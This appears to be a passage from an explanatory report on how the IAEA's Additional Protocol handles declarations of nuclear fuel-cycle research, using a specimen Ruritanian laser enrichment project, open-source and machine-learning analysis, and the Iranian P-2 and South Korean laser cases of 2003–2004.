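The IAEA adds that details "are not required or needed". For example, in another Ruritanian project, a university is designing an oven for sintering fuel pellets (heating pressed powder until it becomes a dense solid). According to the entry, the oven must meet "a variety of specified temperature control requirements", but Ruritania does not state them.

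If a description is too vague, the IAEA can ask the state under Article 2.c to expand on or clarify it, to the extent relevant to safeguards. The IAEA says it uses this provision routinely. The Protocol sets no deadline for a reply, so the IAEA says in each request how urgent it is.

### When the state must report

The treaty text, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), requires a state to send its first research declaration within 180 days of its Protocol entering into force. The state must then send an update by 15 May each year, covering the previous calendar year. Ruritania's Protocol entered into force on 30 April 2001, so its first declaration was due by 27 October, and it sent one on 14 October.

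The state only needs to send new entries for projects that have changed. If an update does not mention a project, the IAEA assumes that the earlier entry still holds. When a project ends, the state should report it one last time so that the IAEA does not assume it is continuing.

Under this timetable, a project that starts in early January need not appear in a research declaration until 15 May of the following year, more than 16 months later. A short project could be over by then. The IAEA may get earlier notice from the Article 2.a.(x) declaration, in which a state reports its approved plans for the next ten years, including planned research. But that declaration is also updated only once a year, and a small study may never appear in a national plan.

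### The Ruritanian laser study

The Ruritanian project on enriching uranium with lasers is the IAEA's fullest example of how these declarations fit together. Atoms or molecules that contain different isotopes absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, so a carefully tuned laser can excite those containing one isotope and leave most of the others unexcited. A chemical or physical step then separates the two groups.

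Ruritania declared the project in October 2001 as two entries, because the work had two phases in different places. The Advanced Projects Agency, a government laboratory, is responsible for both phases. The table shows what Ruritania reported in October 2001 and in its update of 2 May 2002.

| | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel-cycle stage | Enrichment | Enrichment |
| Location | Building RA-18 on a nuclear research site | The laboratory's headquarters |
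| Connection to the state | Private money, government laboratory | Private money, government laboratory |
| Objective | Study whether two commercially available laser systems would work | Estimate the cost of enrichment and design small-scale test equipment |
| Schedule in October 2001 | Just beginning, to finish at the end of 2003 | To finish at the end of 2002 |
| Update in May 2002 | No new entry | Extended to December 2003, to assess all suitable commercial lasers |

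An IAEA analyst would learn a good deal from this. Ruritania is interested in enriching uranium with lasers and has given the work to a government laboratory. The project is still in the feasibility and design stage, and its scope has grown from two laser systems to every suitable one on the market. The cost study was due to finish a year before the feasibility study, but both should now end at about the same time.

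The other declarations describe building RA-18 as a single-floor, 1,070-square-metre centre for developing enrichment technology, where centrifuge manufacturing also takes place. In October 2001 the laboratory leased about a third of the building. By the next update, the laboratory's work had expanded and it leased half, nearly 180 square metres more. In its ten-year plan, Ruritania expects to test the laser method on a small scale between 2003 and 2006 if the first two phases go well.

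The expansion that Ruritania reported in its research update concerns Phase II, which is at the laboratory's headquarters. But the extra space is in RA-18, where Phase I takes place, and Ruritania reported no change to Phase I. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a need for more storage, and the IAEA does not comment on the discrepancy. Still, an analyst who noticed it could ask Ruritania how the laboratory was using the extra space. The discrepancy is visible only because Ruritania identified the building and the phase of the project separately.

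### What an analyst does not learn

The entries contain almost nothing that would help someone build a laser enrichment plant. Ruritania does not give the wavelengths or power of the lasers, the uranium compound it has in mind, or how well the method separates isotopes. It mentions a design for test equipment but does not supply it.

The update also leaves out results. The team may have added more lasers because the first two performed badly, or because they did well enough to justify a wider comparison. The update fits both explanations, but they have very different implications for how soon Ruritania could enrich uranium this way. In ONR's adaptation of the same imaginary project for British operators, the operator reports that it completed the feasibility study of the two lasers at the end of 2021, but not whether either was suitable.

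The description also leaves out some facts that an inspector might want, even though they would give away no technology. Ruritania says that the project has private funding but does not name the sponsor. For private research with no link to the state, the IAEA asks for the name and address of any sponsor other than the organisation doing the work. Its list for state-linked research does not include the sponsor's details. A private company that pays a government laboratory to study enrichment can therefore remain anonymous in the declaration, unless the state volunteers the name or the IAEA asks for it.

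Ruritania also doesn't specify how highly it intends to enrich the uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons designers generally want about 90 percent. A successful laser process might be able to produce either, but in the specimen, "uranium enrichment" is a sufficient description of the project's application.

A declaration of this kind is therefore better for locating research than for judging how far it has progressed. Reporting whether the team has met its objectives gives a rough indication of progress, but its usefulness depends on how the state words those objectives. For example, a team can meet the objective "conduct a feasibility study" even if it finds that the idea won't work.

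An annual update can also contradict the previous year's declaration. In ONR's specimen update for the laser project, the operator writes that work on the first objective "has just begun", although it had reported the same objective as complete a year earlier. The wording is probably left over from an older draft. In a real declaration, ONR should catch the contradiction before the declaration reaches the IAEA.

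### Who may see the declaration

Even a short description can be sensitive. A laser vendor or a rival laboratory might want to know that Ruritania had widened its search to every suitable system on the market. Article 15 of the Protocol therefore requires the IAEA to maintain a "stringent regime" to protect commercial, technological and industrial secrets and other confidential information it receives, whether from states' declarations or inspectors' visits.

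The IAEA's confidentiality regime must include principles for handling confidential information, conditions in staff contracts, and procedures for breaches or alleged breaches. The Board approves the regime and reviews it periodically. The IAEA was updating its confidentiality rules as it introduced the new safeguards measures, because some of the measures were potentially sensitive, according to a text published by the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation.

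National law can add penalties for disclosure. The UK's *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* makes it an offence to disclose information obtained under the Act or the Protocol if it relates to a particular business or other activity. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, a fine or both. Exceptions include disclosure with the consent of whoever runs the business or activity, disclosure for the purposes of the Protocol, and disclosure in an emergency that endangers the public. Parliament later amended the Act to exempt from this offence any disclosure of information held by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) that complies with separate rules in the Energy Act 2013.

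The restriction lasts only "so long as the business or activity continues". If a court treated a single research project as the activity, the restriction could end when the project did. It would last much longer if the court looked instead at the company or university as a whole.

Under the same Act, a duty of confidentiality, such as an agreement with a sponsor, does not stop a researcher from volunteering information that ONR needs for the declaration. It also does not excuse anyone from complying with a formal ONR notice demanding that information. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information carries the same maximum penalty as unlawful disclosure.

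ONR does not expect most entries to need these protections. It tells operators in its question-and-answer page, *Additional protocol with the IAEA*, that it will seek only the information the Protocol requires, and that in most cases this will not be confidential.

### Managed access at a research site

Inspectors who visit a laboratory could see far more than the state wrote in its declaration. Managed access limits how much sensitive information they receive, while confidentiality rules restrict what the IAEA does with information it already has. In their history of the negotiations, Rosenthal and colleagues treat managed access and the protection of safeguards information as separate issues.

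Under Article 7, a state can request managed access to prevent the spread of information that could help others make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is necessary to provide "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities, and to resolve questions about whether the state's declarations are correct and complete.

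The Protocol does not prescribe particular methods for protecting sensitive information during inspections. In one Ruritanian example, a private company makes machine tools near the nuclear research site, and the state proposes to cover some of the company's equipment if inspectors visit. A laser laboratory might similarly cover its controls and switch off screens that show operating settings, while letting inspectors walk through the rooms and take samples to check for traces of uranium.

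A state may warn the IAEA in its declaration that a location will need managed access, as Ruritania does for parts of RA-18. The Protocol makes this warning optional, but ONR tells British operators that they must identify the need in the relevant declaration. They should also agree the arrangements before the opening meeting of a visit, where inspectors and their hosts discuss things like cameras, measuring equipment and samples.

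Early warning is useful because a laboratory may have little time to prepare. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice, but inspectors already on a nuclear site for certain other visits, including routine inspections, can ask to enter another building there with only two hours' notice. A laboratory in RA-18 would struggle to work out in two hours which equipment to cover, and a delay could look like an attempt to hide something.

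### Why a general description is useful

An inspector needs to know where the work is, what it is for and when it should end, because the IAEA can compare those facts with outside information. A purchase of hundreds of lasers, for example, would not fit a declared feasibility study. The inspector can look for undeclared uranium without knowing a laser's wavelength, which would be valuable to a competitor.

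The comparison works only if the description is specific about things outsiders could observe. "Research on advanced lasers at a government laboratory" would fit almost any purchase and almost any equipment in the building. "A feasibility study of two commercial laser systems for uranium enrichment, in building RA-18, ending in 2003" rules out much more, without revealing any more technical know-how.

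A dishonest state can write a false description as easily as a true one, partly because the general format does not require it to invent convincing technical data. But if the IAEA asked for such data, states would be more reluctant to declare sensitive projects fully, and the IAEA would accumulate details of enrichment and reprocessing techniques that could help others build weapons if they leaked.

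## How does the IAEA check what it is told about research?

A state writes its own research declaration, so the IAEA can learn little from the text alone about whether it is true. The IAEA checks the declaration mainly by comparing it with everything else it knows about the country. A visit to the laboratory comes late in the process, and the Protocol allows one outside nuclear sites only to resolve a question. Article 4.a also bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" trying to verify what states declare.

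### From a declaration to a visit

The staff who do the comparing form a state evaluation group. According to the IAEA, each group has the expertise to evaluate all the safeguards information about its state and also plans the year's inspections there.

The group first checks whether the declarations agree with each other. Suppose a state reports a project to design reprocessing equipment, but its ten-year plan doesn't mention reprocessing. Analysts can notice this inconsistency without outside information. They then compare the declarations with other evidence, such as inspection results, other states' reports of exports to the country, satellite images and published research.

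If an entry is unclear, a request for clarification under Article 2.c may settle the matter. If there is an inconsistency or an open question, Article 4.d requires the IAEA to give the state an opportunity to explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Even then, the IAEA may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that opportunity. The IAEA compares this procedure to the consultations it has long held about discrepancies in material accounts.

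The last step is complementary access, a visit under the Additional Protocol outside routine inspection. The IAEA must give written notice of why inspectors are coming and what they plan to do. State officials may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them. Afterwards, the IAEA has 60 days to tell the state what its inspectors did. If it had raised any questions, it must also report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

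This order protects a state from being accused over a clerical mistake, but it also gives a dishonest state time to prepare. That is a bigger problem for research than for work with uranium, which tends to leave traces that are hard to remove. A team that has only spun an empty rotor could remove it and leave an ordinary workshop.

### What inspectors may do at a laboratory

The IAEA's right of access depends on where the research takes place and whether the state declared it. The table is based on the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2005), a version for thirteen European states that keeps the model protocol's rules on visits to research locations.

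| | On a nuclear site | At a declared research location elsewhere | At an undeclared location elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for a visit | Selective checks for undeclared material or activities | A question or inconsistency | A question or inconsistency |
| What inspectors may do | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, apply seals | Look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation, examine relevant production and shipping records | Take environmental samples, then look around and measure radiation if the samples don't settle the question |
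| If the state cannot grant entry | The text offers no alternative | It must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA by other means, without delay | The same, or it may offer access to adjacent places |

The Ruritanian laser project falls into two of these columns. Inspectors can visit Phase I, on the nuclear site, without any particular suspicion, but they can visit Phase II, at the laboratory's headquarters, only to resolve a question.

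Inspectors who went to the headquarters might find little to examine, since a cost estimate and an equipment design probably exist only as documents and computer files. The Protocol's list of permitted activities does not include interviewing researchers, reading laboratory notebooks or copying files. The list does allow "other objective measures", but only if the Board has agreed to their use and the IAEA has consulted the state. A state that wants to clear up a question quickly can volunteer more.

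The treaty doesn't define when a state is "unable" to provide access to a laboratory. One possible case is a private owner who refuses entry in a country where officials have no power to force it. The treaty also doesn't define "other means", which might include documents, photographs or a meeting with the researchers somewhere else. A state could abuse this provision, but the evaluation group could take into account a refusal followed by a poor substitute.

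The right-hand column shows a difficulty in checking for research that a state has hidden. Inspectors start with environmental samples, but this kind of research leaves no uranium to find. They would expect a clean sample from a workshop that develops rotors, whether or not the rotors were for centrifuges. Inspectors could then look around the workshop, but the IAEA would first have needed a reason to choose it. Published research is one of the few sources that could supply that reason.

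### How analysts use published research

Barletta, Zarimpas and Zarucki (2016) wrote that the IAEA relied heavily on public information. They considered the agency uniquely placed because it can compare that information with what states declare.

*AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) describes software called the Open-Source Information System, which continuously gathers material from the web. Analysts review and label the material and add what is useful to a library, and specialists validate the information before anyone combines it with other evidence. The sources include scientific papers, news, government records, trade databases and social media. The IAEA also acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, but satellite images are unlikely to show what a university's engineers are studying.

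A scientific paper usually names its authors and their institutions, and often whoever paid for the work. IAEA analyst Regine Schuler told a meeting of the American Nuclear Society that her colleagues extract authors, titles and affiliations from technical publications and use software to find clusters of links, the Exchange Monitor reported. They can then work out which countries are involved in an activity, what kind of material it uses and which foreign institutions take part.

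Joint papers let analysts check the foreign partners that states name in their declarations, and can reveal a project that only one government has declared. But they can also result from activity that neither state has to declare. *Supporting the additional protocol* (2021) notes that the protocol's model text covers a state's own research but not its transfers of technology to other countries. A state that receives a finished design from abroad might have little research to report.

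Patents can add details that papers omit, such as the company that owns an invention. But most patent offices publish an application about 18 months after the inventor files it, and many governments can order a sensitive invention kept secret. A patent application is therefore more likely to help analysts reconstruct an old project than to alert them to a new one.

### The physical model

An analyst who finds a paper on an unusual alloy needs to know whether it relates to the nuclear fuel cycle. The IAEA's main reference for this is its Physical Model, which has a separate volume for each major step of the cycle. The model links observable signs, called indicators, to the processes they could point to. According to *Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis*, state evaluation groups use it to prepare for visits, and open-source analysts use its indicators to decide what to collect.

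Indicators differ greatly in how much they prove. In *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol*, Mayhew (2022) recounts how the IAEA official Richard Hooper explained this to Committee 24 when it was deciding which activities to list in the Protocol. Some indicators are necessary and sufficient conditions for a process that produces nuclear material, while others only suggest one. Hooper put beryllium metal among the weaker signs because a state could achieve the same effects without it. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was a stronger sign because its existence meant there was nuclear material somewhere.

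Most research papers, including those on rotor vibration, are probably weak indicators, like beryllium. Papers on rotor materials that resist uranium hexafluoride would be stronger indicators. Several weak indicators can also be stronger evidence together, for example if a university that studies rotors has just bought high-strength steel and vacuum equipment.

The IAEA can revise the model as technology changes, and intended to do so periodically. The lists of activities and equipment in the Protocol's annexes are harder to change, and by 2022 the Board had never amended them. Even when revised, the model describes known processes, so it will be least helpful with a new method of enrichment, which is the kind of research an inspectorate would most want to learn about early.

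### How well can software find the relevant papers?

Analysts find papers mainly by using search terms, which Parada and colleagues point out works only if the chosen words appear in the text. The IAEA has built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by fuel-cycle step. The most informative published tests of such sorting come from outside the IAEA, several of them from South Korea.

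Yoon and Shin, of the Korean safeguards authority, acknowledged in *A Conceptual Design of the Information Analysis System* (2018) that some of South Korea's government-funded research projects had gone unreported and that the IAEA had occasionally found them. They proposed a system that would collect research papers and identify those about the fuel cycle, so that the state could find its own omissions before the IAEA did.

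Han, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Classification of Nuclear Fuel Cycle Related Documents*, tested methods for such a system. One was a neural network that learned from documents labelled by people to separate fuel-cycle documents from others, with equal numbers of each. Its accuracy was 100 percent with a collection of 600 documents, 94.7 percent with 1,800 and 76.7 percent with 3,000. The researchers suspected that the larger collections covered too wide a mix of subjects. More examples would normally help a method like this, so the perfect score on the smallest collection is probably a poor guide to its performance in real use.

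They also tried methods that group similar documents without any labels. These put 591 of 600 documents in the right group when separating nuclear from non-nuclear ones. The methods were much worse at picking out documents about the fuel cycle. They correctly grouped 284 of 300 fuel-cycle documents, or about 95 percent, but wrongly put 172 of the 300 others in the same group, a false-alarm rate of 57 percent.

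Half of the documents in these tests were about the fuel cycle, but in practice the share is far smaller. Lee, Kim and Ahn (2023), in *Classification of Nuclear Fuel Cycle-Related R&D Activities using Content Validity Verification*, searched South Korea's database of government-funded projects for words such as "nuclear" and "uranium". They removed duplicates and medical projects, then asked panels of 30 and 35 safeguards experts to judge the rest from titles and summaries. A project was classified as related to the fuel cycle if about two-thirds of the panel considered it so. The experts selected 29 of 495 projects from 2020 (about 6 percent) and 53 of 430 from 2021 (about 12 percent).

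If the grouping method had the same detection and false-alarm rates on the 495 projects, it would find 27 of the 29 relevant ones but also flag about 267 others. An analyst would have to read nearly 300 summaries to find those 27. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure because a program that rejected every project would be 94 percent accurate while missing all 29 relevant ones.

The experts' judgements are also an imperfect standard. Lee and colleagues asked whether a topic was "related to the nuclear fuel cycle", which is looser than the Protocol's "specifically related". Even for the top-ranked project of 2020, on a process for reducing oxides, only 28 of the 30 panellists said yes.

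Another approach is to look at who wrote a paper. *Nuclear fuel cycle–related R&D classification for implementing the IAEA's additional protocol* (Lee, Song and Yang, 2021) found that papers on the same topic tended to share authors and references. A combined method that used author lists found a particularly large share of the relevant papers (high recall). This could help with a paper whose vocabulary looks innocent but whose authors usually write about enrichment, though it would help less with a new team.

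American researchers have worked with larger collections. *NukeLM* describes a language model trained further on about 1.5 million abstracts from a US Department of Energy database, partly so that it could recognise fuel-cycle papers. *Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2023) uses 33,517 papers from 2000 to 2019 to identify influential authors in different nuclear topics.

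Some of the same researchers have tried to predict where a scientist's work is heading. Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2024), in *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications*, used 29,196 records from Scopus, a large database of academic literature. They treated each author's sequence of papers as a path towards an unknown goal and estimated which goal best explained it. They tested the method on a civil nuclear technology and present the result as a proof of concept. In an earlier account of the method, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method*, Thomas, Weems and colleagues (2023) called for more research on how overlap between paths to different goals affects the results. Such overlap is important for safeguards because an engineer who goes on to design flywheels and one who goes on to design centrifuges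 may publish similar early papers.

Newer AI systems may improve the sorting, but the IAEA does not plan to let them make decisions. In January 2025 it brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI. Its report on the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), says AI already helps to find and prioritise open-source information but cannot replace analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. It also suggests considering smaller, more transparent models for classifying text, because large language models sometimes invent plausible answers.

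Working out where research takes place is also difficult. Argonne National Laboratory's *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* tested how well large language models extract locations from public text. Ambiguous place names, vague descriptions and misinformation often make the answers unreliable. To match a paper to a declared laboratory, an analyst needs to identify the right building, and many universities have several campuses.

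### A university that publishes on rotors

Suppose a state has told the IAEA that it has no enrichment research to declare. An analyst then finds three papers from a university in that state about the vibration of thin cylinders spinning at very high speed. Such vibration is a central problem in centrifuge design, but the papers do not mention uranium. There are many innocent explanations, and each suggests a different next step.

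| Possible explanation | Next step |
|---|---|
| The rotors are for flywheels, vacuum pumps or turbines | Look for operating speeds, materials and sponsors in the papers |
| The work is basic research on vibration | Apply the IAEA's two-question test, and look for later projects with a definite application |
| The university and its sponsor are private, with no link to the state | Check the separate declaration of private research, then ask the state how it looks for such work |
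| The project ended before the Protocol came into force | Find out when the experiments took place, since papers can appear years later |
| The project is too new to appear in a declaration | Check the ten-year plan and the next annual update |
| The experiments took place in another country | Identify the laboratory and who paid, because a state must also declare research it funds abroad |
| The state reported the work elsewhere, for example with research that uses uranium | Search its other declarations for the address and project name |
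| Officials did not know about the project | Ask the state, which can correct its declaration at any time |

The analyst can take most of these steps without contacting the state. Many such cases probably end with the first or second explanation, since mechanical engineers have long studied fast rotors.

If the doubts remain, the IAEA can ask the state under Article 2.c to clarify information it has "provided". This can apply even when the state never mentioned the research, because under the IAEA's guidelines a state with no research to report should enter "Nothing to Declare", and the IAEA can ask it to explain that entry. A good reply would identify the sponsor and the intended use, which the analyst could compare with the papers and with the university's purchases.

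If the reply were evasive, the IAEA could pursue the matter under Article 4.d and then request a visit. Because the state never declared the university as a research location, the IAEA would have only the weakest access right in the earlier table, unless the laboratory were on a nuclear site. Inspectors would take samples, presumably find no uranium, and then look at the rotors. They might recognise fittings for a corrosive gas. If they saw only a bare cylinder on a test stand, they would still depend on documents and explanations to learn what it was for.

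### What analysts cannot find

This example began with published papers. A government that was secretly developing centrifuges could forbid its engineers to publish, and then none of these searches would find anything. The searches are better at finding research that officials overlooked, or early work that a university published before anyone saw its military value.

Relevant papers on dual-use subjects, those with both nuclear and ordinary applications, can be hard to find among the many innocent ones. Even the Korean search, which used plainly nuclear words, returned projects on organic semiconductors and catalysts for hydrogen fuel cells. Finding the university in the example would require search terms such as "rotor" or "bearing", because its papers do not use the word "uranium", but those terms would also return a large part of the mechanical engineering literature.

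Coverage is uneven across languages because an English search term will not find a paper written entirely in Korean or Portuguese. Yoon and Shin planned to connect their system to Korean research databases because most of the relevant papers were not on the open web, and they expected some websites to block automated collection. The IAEA would have to solve similar problems in many countries, and would probably solve them best in the languages its analysts read.

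A state could also publish something false. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that mistakes or deliberate deception could compromise open sources, including scientific literature. For example, a government might publish a few papers about flywheels to make it look as if a centrifuge workshop had been working on them.

Sometimes, though, missing publications are a sign of secret work. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Early in 1942 Flerov looked through foreign journals in a university library in Voronezh to see how other physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet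 Union build a bomb.

Flerov was right about the Americans, who had begun withholding papers on fission in 1940, at first by voluntary agreement. Soviet spies had already obtained reports on British work on a bomb, but Flerov reached his conclusion by looking through journals.

The inference was possible because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939, and the people who stopped publishing were well known. An analyst today could look for an enrichment group that suddenly stops publishing, but the group may have lost its funding, or its leader may have retired or joined a company that keeps its results confidential. A careful government could also avoid leaving a gap by letting its known experts keep publishing harmless work or by recruiting engineers who had never published.

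## What has the research clause caught, and what has it missed?

The IAEA does not appear to have published a finding that any state broke Article 2.a.(i). The most detailed evidence about hidden research comes from Iran and South Korea in 2003 and 2004, when both were preparing their first declarations under the Protocol. The IAEA investigated past nuclear work in each country and told its Board what the scientists had done and how inspectors had learned of it.

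### Iran's work on the P-2 centrifuge

On 21 October 2003, under pressure from the Board, Iran sent the IAEA a letter that it said covered the full scope of its nuclear activities, including a complete history of its centrifuge research. The letter described work on the P-1, an early European design, but did not mention the more advanced P-2. The P-2's rotor is made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and has bellows, which are thin, flexible sections that help a long rotor survive the speeds at which it vibrates violently.

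According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gaps Seen in Iran's Nuclear Disclosure*, the IAEA began to suspect that Iran had P-2 drawings after interviewing former Iranian officials and examining centrifuges that Libya had bought from the same secret suppliers. It asked Iran about the drawings in early January 2004. On 20 January, Iran admitted that it had received them in the 1990s and had tested rotors.

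*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, the IAEA's February 2004 report to its Board, describes how Iran's atomic energy organisation hired a private company in Tehran to develop a P-2 centrifuge. The owner thought that Iran could not make the steel rotor with bellows, so he designed a shorter one from carbon composite that would run below the speeds at which it vibrates badly. He made seven rotors of various sizes and tested them mechanically, without nuclear material. After June 2003 the equipment went to another Tehran company, where Iran had also hidden P-1 equipment from inspectors.

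Article 2.a.(i) was meant to reveal this kind of research. A state body paid for work on enrichment, and the contractor did it in a private workshop that inspectors had no routine reason to visit.

### What Iran had to declare, and when

Iranian officials first said that they had been short of time and had neglected to include the P-2. The IAEA found this "difficult to comprehend". In February 2004 the officials added a legal argument, which they developed in comments published in the IAEA's *Communication of 5 March 2004 from the Permanent Mission* (2004). They argued that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to report the drawings or the rotors, because it was not building a plant of this design and had used no nuclear material. Iran said it would include the research in its declarations under the Protocol when those fell due. It also denied hiding anything. It wrote that its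 experts had mentioned research on other rotors in the summer of 2003, and that a small rotor of a different design had been on display at the Natanz enrichment site when the IAEA's Director General visited in February 2003.

In the *Secretariat response to Comments and Explanatory notes provided by Iran in INFCIRC/628* (2004), the IAEA's staff accepted much of Iran's legal argument. Iran would have had to report a decision to build a plant using the design, even before any uranium arrived. If it had made no such decision, as it claimed, the safeguards agreement did not oblige it to report importing the design or having the rotor tubes. But the staff rejected Iran's claim that it had been open. A researcher had told them in June 2003 about unsuccessful work on composite rotors. However, he had also said that he used only published information and had no drawings or foreign help.

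The Protocol did not yet require a declaration either. Iran agreed on 10 November 2003 to follow the Protocol, and signed it on 18 December. Iran calculated that its first declarations were due on 18 June 2004, and sent them on 21 May. Its omission in October 2003 therefore broke no duty to declare research. The Director General called the omission "a matter of serious concern" because Iran had promised a complete account. In November 2004 the IAEA reviewed Iran's breaches of its safeguards agreement and described them as failures to report nuclear material and the facilities that handled it.

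It is also unclear whether the research clause would have brought the P-2 project to light later. Iran said the work had ended in June 2003, and a state could argue that Article 2.a.(i) does not cover projects that finished before the Protocol applied. Iran did declare that it foresaw future P-2 research. This was useful to know because Iran was also saying that all such work had stopped, but the IAEA had already been asking about the P-2 for months.

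### An account that kept changing

In January 2004 Iran said that it had made all its P-2 components itself, in the contractor's workshop. The IAEA reported that by June Iran had acknowledged importing magnets from Asian suppliers and had said that the composite rotors came from a workshop on a defence industry site. The contractor had also asked a European intermediary about 4,000 magnets suitable for P-2 machines and hinted at larger orders later. He said he had wanted to attract the supplier and get a good price. The IAEA asked Iran how this fitted a small research programme, since an enquiry about thousands of magnets is hard to reconcile with seven rotors.

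The IAEA first told the Board that information about the P-2 had in some cases been "changing or contradictory". Seventeen days later, it corrected this to say that the information had in some cases been incomplete and still lacked clarity.

In October 2004, Iran handed over the contract and the contractor's report, which appeared to confirm its account of the work done in 2002 and 2003. The IAEA still doubted that Iran had obtained the drawings around 1995 and left them unused for seven years. The contractor had adapted the design soon after he said he first saw it, which suggested that someone might have worked on it earlier. A decade later, in a statement published by its state news agency, Iran said the IAEA had since reported that all six outstanding issues in a joint work plan were resolved (IRNA, 2014).

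### South Korea's laser experiments

South Korea's Additional Protocol came into force on 19 February 2004. On 23 August, in connection with its first declaration, the government told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) reports that the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average enrichment of 10.2 percent and a maximum of 77 percent.

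South Korea should have reported the experiments under its existing safeguards agreement because they used uranium, and the IAEA judged the failure on that basis. The case shows what can happen when a government has to account for its laboratories' research, although it was not a breach of Article 2.a.(i). Until that August, South Korea had maintained that its laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material. If that had been true, the research would have belonged in a declaration under Article 2.a.(i).

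The government said it discovered the experiments only in June 2004. The Nautilus Institute, an American research organisation, reports in *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* that KAERI did not tell its ministry until late that month, and suggests that KAERI had thought it could conceal such a small amount of uranium. The equipment was originally meant to separate isotopes of gadolinium, a metal that absorbs neutrons. About 14 scientists took part, and according to the government only KAERI's president had authorised the work. A ministry that relied on the programme's official description could easily have missed the experiments.

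The IAEA had also asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. After the Protocol came into force, South Korea let inspectors in but said they could take environmental samples only once it had submitted its declaration. Officials therefore knew that sampling was likely to follow. The prospect that inspectors might find traces of uranium may have prompted the disclosure as much as the declaration requirement did.

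South Korea's August declaration still left out some of its work on converting uranium to metal, which the IAEA discovered only through its own checks. In October, after the IAEA asked about information it had found in open sources, South Korea said it had tried to enrich uranium chemically between 1979 and 1981. Separately, inspectors had found traces of plutonium near a research reactor in Seoul in 1997, and in March 2004 South Korea acknowledged the experiment that explained them. The IAEA considered the failures to report serious despite the small quantities involved, but found no sign that the experiments had continued. The Board concluded its discussions in November 2004.

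### How the IAEA found out

Two more Iranian examples are less well known. Iran developed a pulsed column to purify uranium at a new conversion plant. After testing smaller columns, its engineers built a full-size one and tested it without nuclear material. They described this work when IAEA experts asked why the plant's purification process differed from the foreign supplier's design. In December 2003, inspectors visiting laboratories at Karaj found two mass spectrometers, instruments that measure the proportions of isotopes in a sample. Iran had left them out of its October letter, although it had used them in its laser enrichment programme. The IAEA later found no uranium particles in the samples it took from them, so sampling alone would not have shown what they were for.

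| Activity | Nuclear material | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Iran: P-2 rotor tests | None | Interviews with former officials and evidence from other countries |
| Iran: full-size pulsed column | None in the cold test | Comparison of the plant with its design documents |
| Iran: two mass spectrometers | Measured samples for laser enrichment | A complementary access visit |
| South Korea: laser enrichment | 3.5 kg of natural uranium | Government disclosure, after inspectors had sought access |
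| South Korea: plutonium separation | 2.5 kg of depleted uranium | Environmental samples |
| South Korea: chemical enrichment | 700 g of natural uranium powder | Open-source information |
| South Korea: conversion to metal | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | IAEA checks after the laser disclosure |

Of these seven discoveries, four came mainly from inspectors' work, two from outside information and one from a state's own search. None began with an analyst noticing something wrong in a research declaration. But this is not a fair test of the clause, because five of the seven came to light before or as the country filed its first declaration.

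Little evidence has been published on how the clause works in ordinary use, in states that already send declarations. The closest thing to a record is Yoon and Shin's mention of unreported projects in South Korea. They did not say how many there were or what they concerned, but the omissions seem more likely to reflect a ministry not knowing about the projects than secret weapons work.

Both governments had also claimed that research involved no nuclear material when it did. In February 2003 Iran said it had developed its P-1 centrifuges through computer simulation and rotor tests without uranium. IAEA experts concluded that Iran could not have reached the level they saw at Natanz that way, and in October Iran admitted to tests with uranium gas. A dishonest state could make the same claim in a research declaration, though it would have to name a place where inspectors might later take samples.

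### What the IAEA can no longer see in Iran

Iran has applied the Protocol for only about seven of the 23 years since it signed. At the start of 2006 the IAEA (2006) still described Iran's declarations as timely, but Iran stopped applying the Protocol soon afterwards. It applied the Protocol again only from 2016 to 2021, under the nuclear deal of 2015. Iran has never ratified the Protocol, and the EU has called on it to ratify and resume applying the Protocol.

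The 2015 deal had also let the IAEA monitor centrifuge manufacturing more closely than the Protocol alone does. Iran removed the monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) says that it then lost track of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran was producing and holding, and that it will not be able to restore this knowledge. Losing track of production also makes research harder to follow, because a new type of rotor leaving a workshop is one of the few visible signs that a new design is progressing.

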